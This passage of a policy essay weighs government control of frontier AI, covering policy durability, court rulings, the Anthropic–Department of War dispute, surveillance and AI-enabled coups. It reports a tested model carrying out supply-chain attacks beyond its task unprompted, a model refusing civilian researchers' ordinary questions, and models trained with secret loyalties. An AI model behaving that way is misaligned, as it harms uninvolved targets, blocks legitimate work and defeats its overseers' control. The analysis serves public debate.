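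Companies that waited benefited from both the chip framework and the European delay, and they may expect the same next time. Beier and MacCarthy warn that one-off export directives leave the industry in "perpetual instability", but they offer no measurements. Other industries provide better evidence. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), the economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found that firms heavily exposed to government policy invested less when uncertainty about it rose. Nobody has shown how much AI developers cut their safety spending because of policy uncertainty.

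Government experts may also leave. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied the careers of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021). Senior career staff left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly from agencies whose views differed from the new president's. An AI agency would struggle to replace such staff because AI developers pay much more for the same skills. The AI Safety Institute's first director left within three weeks of Trump's inauguration.

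Foreign governments have reason to doubt American promises too. President Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 without asking the Senate to ratify them as a treaty, and Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018. If an American president offered to slow AI development in return for Chinese restraint, Beijing would have to consider that the next president might abandon the deal.

### Statutes and treaties

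A statute is harder to undo than an executive action because both houses of Congress and the president usually have to agree to repeal it. Lewis tested whether this makes agencies last longer by studying 423 agencies the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, 59 per cent no longer existed. Agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive 15 years than those created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive 50.

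In Lewis's model, a trait with coefficient *b* multiplies an agency's typical lifetime by *e^b*. Creation by statute has a coefficient of 0.49, which makes the typical lifetime about 1.6 times as long. Requiring members from both parties makes it about 3.2 times as long, though that estimate is imprecise because only 23 agencies had such a rule. These figures measure whether an organisation survives, not whether it keeps its policy. Lewis does not count a simple change of name as an ending, so the AI Safety Institute might well count as a survivor in his data.

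Congress is slow to provide this protection. Eleven AI bills passed a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). They came from a draft so broad that it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. The draft would have established the federal testing centre in law with $300 million over three years, but its audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

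A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending that order for about a year while he arranged a sale. An AI statute would be less vulnerable to this if people outside the administration, such as state attorneys general, could also enforce it in court.

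Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so Democrats could not approve one alone. That makes a treaty more credible than a president's word, but it isn't permanent. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress, although he did so 30 years after the United States ratified it in 1972, which would be a very long time in AI development.

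### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some regulators by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for misconduct or neglect. Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 because they did not fit his priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president. It overruled a 1935 precedent and held that officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will, so that they answer to the president, who answers to voters.

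An AI commission that wrote rules and fined developers would almost certainly exercise executive power. It could not easily copy the Federal Reserve, which the Court treats differently because of its history. On the same day that it allowed the president to fire an FTC member, the Court voted 5–4 to leave a Federal Reserve governor in office while she contests her dismissal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision as narrow. Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects policy may now swing more between administrations.

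The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before a commission can act. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, with at most three held by one party, and needs four votes for any decision. The president's party could not weaken a rule alone, but the president could dismiss the two opposing members and leave the commission without enough votes to decide anything.

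Emptying the commission would help developers if they may release models unless officials object, because no one would be there to object. But if developers need a licence, an empty commission could not grant one, so a president who wanted faster releases would gain nothing by emptying it. The automatic approval that Beier and MacCarthy propose would remove this protection.

### State laws and federal preemption

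State laws can keep some rules in place when federal policy changes. Suppose a federal safety law and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each have a 15 per cent yearly chance of repeal. If the repeals are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the four lasts ten years is 58 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one law alone. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove all three state laws at once.

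Congress has so far resisted preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reports. A later attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed, and Republican leaders then considered adding it to children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. In March 2026 a White House framework proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep general laws on fraud and child protection.

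The administration has also tried to act without Congress. Two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority. Before any court decided the question, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. State statutes are therefore vulnerable to federal pressure even without preemption.

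The technology industry reasonably complains about inconsistent rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that these rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but these cover every kind of AI, and very few states regulate frontier safety. The planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, so stricter state laws would still apply if a later administration neglected the federal one.

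### Companies change their minds too

Leaving decisions to developers would not make policy stable. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, and it disbanded the team responsible ten months later. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. A year later, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause development.

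A company can reverse a policy in a single meeting and need not explain why. A federal agency that repeals an ordinary rule must publish its reasons, and opponents can challenge them. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency had not justified it properly. This comparison favours government, though less so for executive orders and export controls, which are easier to change.

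When a government reverses a rule, it frees every developer from it at once, whereas when one company drops a pledge, its competitors may keep theirs. A government that replaces many private pledges with a single rule therefore needs to make that rule more durable than the pledges were.

### Reversal as a way to correct mistakes

Some reversals improve policy. The Commerce Department's withdrawal of its June directive after 18 days restored customers' access to two useful models. The European Commission defended its delay partly on the ground that technical standards were not ready, and companies could hardly have complied without them. AI also changes so fast that a rule nobody could amend would soon be useless or harmful. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes freezing state laws for that long, in a panel discussion that Keith reported.

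Governments can commit to a policy and still allow it to change. Kydland and Prescott object to choosing whatever looks best at each moment, but a rule can specify in advance how policy will respond to new facts. Congress could, for example, tell an agency to adjust the computing threshold every year by a published formula. Developers would then know how officials would set the threshold for 2030, even without knowing the exact figure.

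The law could also make some changes easier than others. An emergency suspension that expires unless officials renew it, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, limits the harm from a mistaken order. Dropping a safety test by mistake could lead to a catastrophe that no later government could reverse, so officials should first have to publish evidence that the test is unnecessary.

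## The state as a source of AI risk

A government that can give orders to frontier developers might use their models to fight wars before the models are reliable, to monitor its own citizens, or to help a leader stay in power illegally. Anyone who wants the state to make AI safer has to weigh these dangers against the ones it would remove.

### Unreliable systems in war

Armies compete much as developers do, and a commander may lose soldiers while waiting for a better system. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), issued an AI strategy that ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. In it, he also told officials to require permission for "any lawful use" in every AI contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross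 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

A state can lawfully use a system that is not good enough for the task. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot. The operators had very little time to question the computer's output.

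AI makes this problem worse by letting armed forces choose targets faster. If a model identifies targets correctly 99 per cent of the time and an air force strikes 1,000 of them, about ten strikes will hit the wrong people or buildings. The US military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Human reviewers can catch errors only if they have enough time and some evidence that did not come from the model.

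Military systems also get less outside scrutiny because few outsiders can use a classified system. Even advice on military technology can be hard for outsiders to see. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge called the work of Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future weapons co-led by Elon Musk, "entirely opaque and closed to the public". Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that President Trump has also directed federal contractors to work with the White House when Congress asks about their government work.

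Secret government uses of AI still face some checks. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and some members of Congress can see classified programmes. But most of the people doing this checking work for the government that wants to use the system.

### Surveillance and repression

The best evidence that AI helps governments control their citizens comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government purchases. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

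Officials might have been planning those purchases anyway, so the economists used the weather to test whether unrest caused them. Good weather brings more people out to protest but gives officials no other obvious reason to buy cameras. Unrest caused by good weather also led to purchases. Using the same method, they found that the purchases worked, since areas that had already bought more of the technology had less unrest than others when the weather favoured protest.

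The AI companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49 per cent more software than before, including products for private customers. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other. The study counts unrest through news reports, which is a weakness because a government that watches people closely may also be good at keeping protests out of the news.

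Language models extend this kind of control from people's faces to what they write. Suppose 340 million people each write 1,000 words a day. Reading everything at 250 words a minute would take 2.8 million people working eight-hour days. With a model priced at $0.10 per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), it would cost about $45,000 a day. A government would no longer need millions of readers, though collecting the messages would cost far more than reading them.

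Some officials are already interested in using AI for surveillance. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, probably linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the system. Two months later the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described Chinese work on language models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to monitor what speakers of those languages say online.

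Democracies use such tools as well. In 2025 American immigration officers began identifying people in the street with Mobile Fortify, a facial-recognition phone app. The news site 404 Media obtained a government document stating that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Unlike Uyghurs, Americans can challenge this in court and vote against it.

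### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US government's dispute with Anthropic concerned both military use and surveillance. The Department of Defense had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control.

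In autumn 2025 the department insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. According to Judge Rita Lin's account of the undisputed facts, Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

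On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

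Hegseth then made two formal designations, both dated 3 March, one under a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both laws let the department exclude a risky supplier, but designations under them have to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in California over the first and in Washington over the second.

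The department argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to fight, so a company should not have a veto over lawful operations. It also feared that Claude might refuse a task during a battle. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He agrees that courts must be able to review national security decisions, but argues that a military cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

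Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door once the department was using it. Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat, he had threatened to declare it essential to national security. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment, told Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin noted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose these wider penalties.

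On 25 September a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law, FASCSA, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-judge majority. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They also held that the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks of military AI, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label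 on Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

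| | California ruling, August | D.C. Circuit ruling, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The department's procedural errors | Harmful | Harmless |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans | The department can still exclude Claude from its systems and contract work |

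The laws' different wording explains why one designation survived and the other did not, but not why the judges disagreed about the government's motive, since both courts had largely the same record. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, because he would have dropped his threats if Anthropic had accepted the terms. But the order barring contractors from all business with Anthropic went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems, which supports Lin's view that Hegseth wanted to punish the company.

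The evidence that Claude might fail in battle was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes one example, in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a civilian agency. This is apparently the incident in Lin's order, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used the ordinary commercial Claude and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority's worry about future models is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic could train new restrictions into them and the department's tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations.

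Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. That same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the company had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer might have accepted the department's terms in February.

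OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either the department is willing to accept such limits after all, or OpenAI's wording restricts it less than Anthropic's did. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

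### Coups without soldiers

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991 a special unit of the KGB, the Soviet security service, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out. Within hours of the declaration, the legislators voted to end martial law.

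Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. As AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader will need fewer people who might refuse orders. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one person instead of to the law. That loyalty could be open, as when a president orders the military to use systems that obey only him, or secret, as when someone at an AI company trains it into a model. A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping to itself the best models for planning, hacking or weapons design.

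Suppose a coup needs ten military units, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). If AI systems that always obey replace seven of the units, the coup depends on only three human units, and its chance of success rises to about 51 per cent. In practice, soldiers watch one another, so units often obey or refuse together, which would make the increase smaller.

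The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, which no army has yet. AI could also make coups harder, since a developer could train every military model to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened soldiers would. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar. The D.C. Circuit's decision could make such training difficult, because it treats restrictions trained into a model as manipulation whatever the developer's reason. But to exclude a model for refusing to help with a coup, the department would have to call that refusal a threat to national security, which even a deferential court might reject.

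The effect of government leadership on this danger depends on its form. A single national AI project would give a few officials exclusive access to the best models. A regulator that could only block releases would not get a model to use against anyone.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

States can also cause disasters by accident. On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons four years earlier. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the equipment without replacing it.

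Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map of where the victims had been that day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The researchers calculated that less than a gram of spores might have caused the outbreak.

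More open governments make similar mistakes but find it harder to hide them. In 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that an Army site in Utah had sent it live anthrax samples instead of dead ones. The Pentagon investigated and admitted within months that the site had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

In both cases the government was supervising itself. Britain's Explosives Act left the same gap by exempting the government's own sites. If a state trained its own frontier models, it would need inspectors who did not answer to the agency running the project.

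### Comparing the two risks

Let *Δp* be the reduction in the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by private developers, and *L_p* the loss from it. Let *Δs* be the increase in the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by the state, and *L_s* that loss. State control is worth having only if:

Δp × L_p > Δs × L_s

Suppose state control cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by private actors from 1 to 0.6 per cent, and the catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. Control then saves an expected $80 billion a year. But suppose it also creates a 2 per cent yearly chance that a leader will try to use the new powers to take over the country, and a takeover would also cost $20 trillion. The attempt succeeds only if the courts, the legislature and the press all fail to stop it.

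| Chance that each check fails | Added chance of a takeover | Expected loss per year | Is control worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016% | $3.2 billion | Yes |
| 50% | 0.25% | $50 billion | Yes |
| 60% | 0.43% | $86 billion | No |
| 80% | 1.02% | $205 billion | No |

In this example, state control stops being worthwhile when each check fails more than about 58 per cent of the time. Nobody can measure these chances well. The table also assumes that the checks fail independently, but a leader who has frightened the judges may have frightened the newspapers too. If all three checks fail together 20 per cent of the time, the added chance of a takeover is 0.4 per cent, and state control brings no net benefit. The result also depends on how much worse one catastrophe is than the other. Unlike extinction, a dictatorship might end one day, but AI could help it last much longer than past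 dictatorships.

The inequality includes only the risk that state control adds. The Chinese government can already give orders to its AI companies and buy their surveillance tools, so a new power to stop dangerous models might add little risk there, even though Chinese courts and newspapers are weak checks on the government. The same power might add more risk in a country with strong courts and a free press, because the government there starts with less control over companies.

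### Reducing the danger from the state

Leaving AI to companies would not prevent a takeover either. Davidson and colleagues worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, since a chief executive could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later buys. Outside inspectors with legal access to developers would be more likely to find such a loyalty. The private risk in the inequality should therefore include a seizure of power by a developer, which strengthens the case for state control.

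A weak AI regulator would not keep AI out of the military. When the dispute with Anthropic began, no federal official had a general power to stop an AI release, and the Department of War used procurement law. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the department used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Much of the military risk therefore exists with or without government leadership on AI, and is not a reason to oppose that leadership.

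New government powers over AI would make officials' threats more effective. In February Hegseth could threaten Anthropic's government work and its business with military contractors. If he had also been able to block its next model, he could have threatened most of its revenue. The power to block releases should therefore belong to an agency that does not buy AI for war or policing, though a president who can dismiss the agency's leaders might still pressure it.

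Congress could write other limits into the same statute. It could forbid officials from using a release order to win contract terms or punish criticism, and require human control over lethal weapons. It could also ban the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, so that this protection would no longer depend on a supplier's terms. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

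The Anthropic case suggests that Congress would have to draft these limits carefully. Both supply-chain laws contained safeguards, and the department violated some of them in each case. Lin enforced one set, but the D.C. Circuit excused the breach of the other because it thought Hegseth would have made the same decision anyway, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. An AI statute could prevent courts from excusing such breaches by making an order lapse automatically if officials skip a required step. It could also define a dangerous model by what the model might do to people, so that refusing a task would not be enough to qualify.

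## Whether governments know enough and act fast enough

Critics of government leadership argue that officials cannot gather the knowledge they need, and that AI will have changed by the time they act. To define a dangerous model in law, for example, Congress has to know what makes a model dangerous, and the definition has to stay useful after the law passes.

### What officials cannot know

In the classic argument about knowledge, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote that an economy relies heavily on local knowledge, such as a manager's awareness that one machine is idle. In his example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, though few of them know why. To do as well, a central planner would have to learn every manufacturer's circumstances, which would keep changing.

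An official who delays a model by three months has a similar problem. The loss from the delay depends on what millions of people would have done with the model, and nobody can list those uses in advance.

Hayek's argument applies less well to danger. The price of tin carries information because buyers pay for tin, but developers mostly do not pay for the risk they impose on strangers, so prices do not reflect that risk. The relevant facts are also less scattered, since a handful of developers hold most of them and the law can make them answer questions. Some of what they know is hard to write down, such as an engineer's sense that a training run has gone wrong. That is a reason for governments to hire people who have done the work. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a state could ban poisonous substances, or require precautions in using them, without undermining competition.

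In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Just Security notes that his own answer was to stop trying to predict harms and keep decisions flexible or reversible. For AI, this favours models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw them within hours. But withdrawing a model does not undo a cyberattack it has already helped with. Reversibility therefore works better against gradual harms, such as job losses, than against sudden ones.

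### How much can change in two years

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In May the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using an 80 per cent success rate. These estimates imply very different amounts of progress over the two years a law might take to pass.

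| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 290 times |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 196 days | 3.7 | About 13 times |

On the middle estimate, AI models could do one-hour tasks when a senator introduced a bill and 64-hour tasks by the time the president signed it.

These figures are uncertain. A correction in March lowered METR's results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models reached that limit in spring 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued. The tasks mostly involve software, and progress in other fields may be slower.

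Rapid progress also makes some rules outdated much faster than others. A threshold of 10^26 operations may soon miss dangerous models. But the AI Kill Switch Act's requirement to report certain incidents within 15 days, described by Broadband Breakfast, would make as much sense for a model 64 times as capable.

### Slow votes and missing measurements

Legislatures have been slow to act. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add some. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

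The US House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-September, the bill was still among the 11 that had not reached the House floor. Saxena reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads the effort, called the process "frustratingly slow", and that 107 Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. The House instead left early and planned to return only after the November elections, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

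Obernolte said in late November that House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Lori Trahan, his Democratic partner on the FRONTIER Act, had by then outlined a different version of that bill, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him.

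The committee agreed unanimously about CAISI, and the main disputes were over state laws, so ignorance does not explain most of this delay. Governments can act quickly once they have the legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release. Even if Congress is slow to pass a law, that law could let an agency respond quickly, provided the agency knows what to look for.

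Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubts that it would. In June 2026 she examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal law and asked what each provision would need to work. She found that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The blueprint's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability also use the term "severe risk" without defining it. Agreeing on definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

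Khan worries most that Congress will override state laws before CAISI works out its measurements, which could leave Americans with neither for years. But the missing measurements don't justify leaving decisions to developers, who lack them too. An insurer, a court or a chief executive would have just as much trouble judging whether a model might escape control.

### What British testers have found

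The UK's AI Security Institute provides the best evidence that a government can understand frontier models. Its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a test of an Anthropic model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and control. The model was the first to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The network had no active defenders, so the institute did not conclude that the model could break into a well-protected company.

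The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a full simulation, Astra sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, against targets outside its task and without being asked. Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September 2026. An ordinary customer could not have run the same test, because only OpenAI could remove the filters.

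That dependence is the main weakness in the British record. The institute tests by agreement, so a developer can refuse access or offer too little time. Its findings on Astra also became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The institute's testers also missed a weakness in Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers found within days of the model's release. Anthropic's own staff had missed it too, so the episode is stronger evidence of the limits of testing than of government.

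### Staff, budgets and pay

State capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out what it decides, varies widely among the main public evaluators.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million for 2025/26 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | €46.5 million initially, from existing programmes |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | The budget would cover about 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials |
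| Pay | Up to about £145,000 for technical staff | Usually capped at just under $200,000 | EU pay scales, with contract specialists starting at roughly €50,000 before allowances |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Legal power to demand it |

Britain has the strongest testing team but cannot force a developer to cooperate. The EU AI Office has that power, but in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside organisations for technical help with AI safety.

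The American centre is much smaller than the British one mostly because its budget is smaller. Britain spends almost nine times as much, although its economy is about an eighth the size. Low salaries do not explain the difference, since the top British salary is worth about $190,000, close to the usual American limit.

The committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew that amendment and another that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts. Vedomosti reports that the package he now hopes to pass includes the higher sum. Congress would still have to approve the spending separately.

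Even then, the centre would struggle to hire. Anthropic has advertised research jobs with salaries above $300,000, before shares. Khan expects a shortage of staff to limit the centre more than a shortage of computing at that budget, because testing a model costs far less than training one. She notes that special hiring rules, like those for the federal chip-subsidy programme, would speed up recruitment but not close the pay gap. Congress could narrow the gap by lifting the pay limit. A hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, half of the proposed budget.

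Many of those specialists would come from the developers they test. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Khan recommends waiting periods and rules that keep officials out of decisions about their former employers.

### Letting private verifiers compete

Governments could instead focus less on how developers make models safe and more on the result. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private companies that could show their methods achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these companies but could choose which. The companies would compete to find better and cheaper tests, while officials would check their results and withdraw licences from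 any whose standards fell.

This is a direct reply to Hayek, because the methods would emerge from competition and officials would not have to discover them. It also keeps decisions about acceptable risk with the public. Hadfield and Freedman point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises thousands of American brokerage firms under a federal regulator. It is a good precedent for delegating technical work but a poor one for competition, since brokers cannot normally switch to a rival supervisor.

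The scheme works best for frequent accidents, which officials can count. Suppose the government wants the yearly risk of a catastrophe below 0.1 per cent, and a careless verifier lets developers run a risk of 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A verifier that met the target exactly would have a 99 per cent chance of the same clean record, so officials could not tell the two apart by their results. They would have to judge the verifiers' methods, which requires the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

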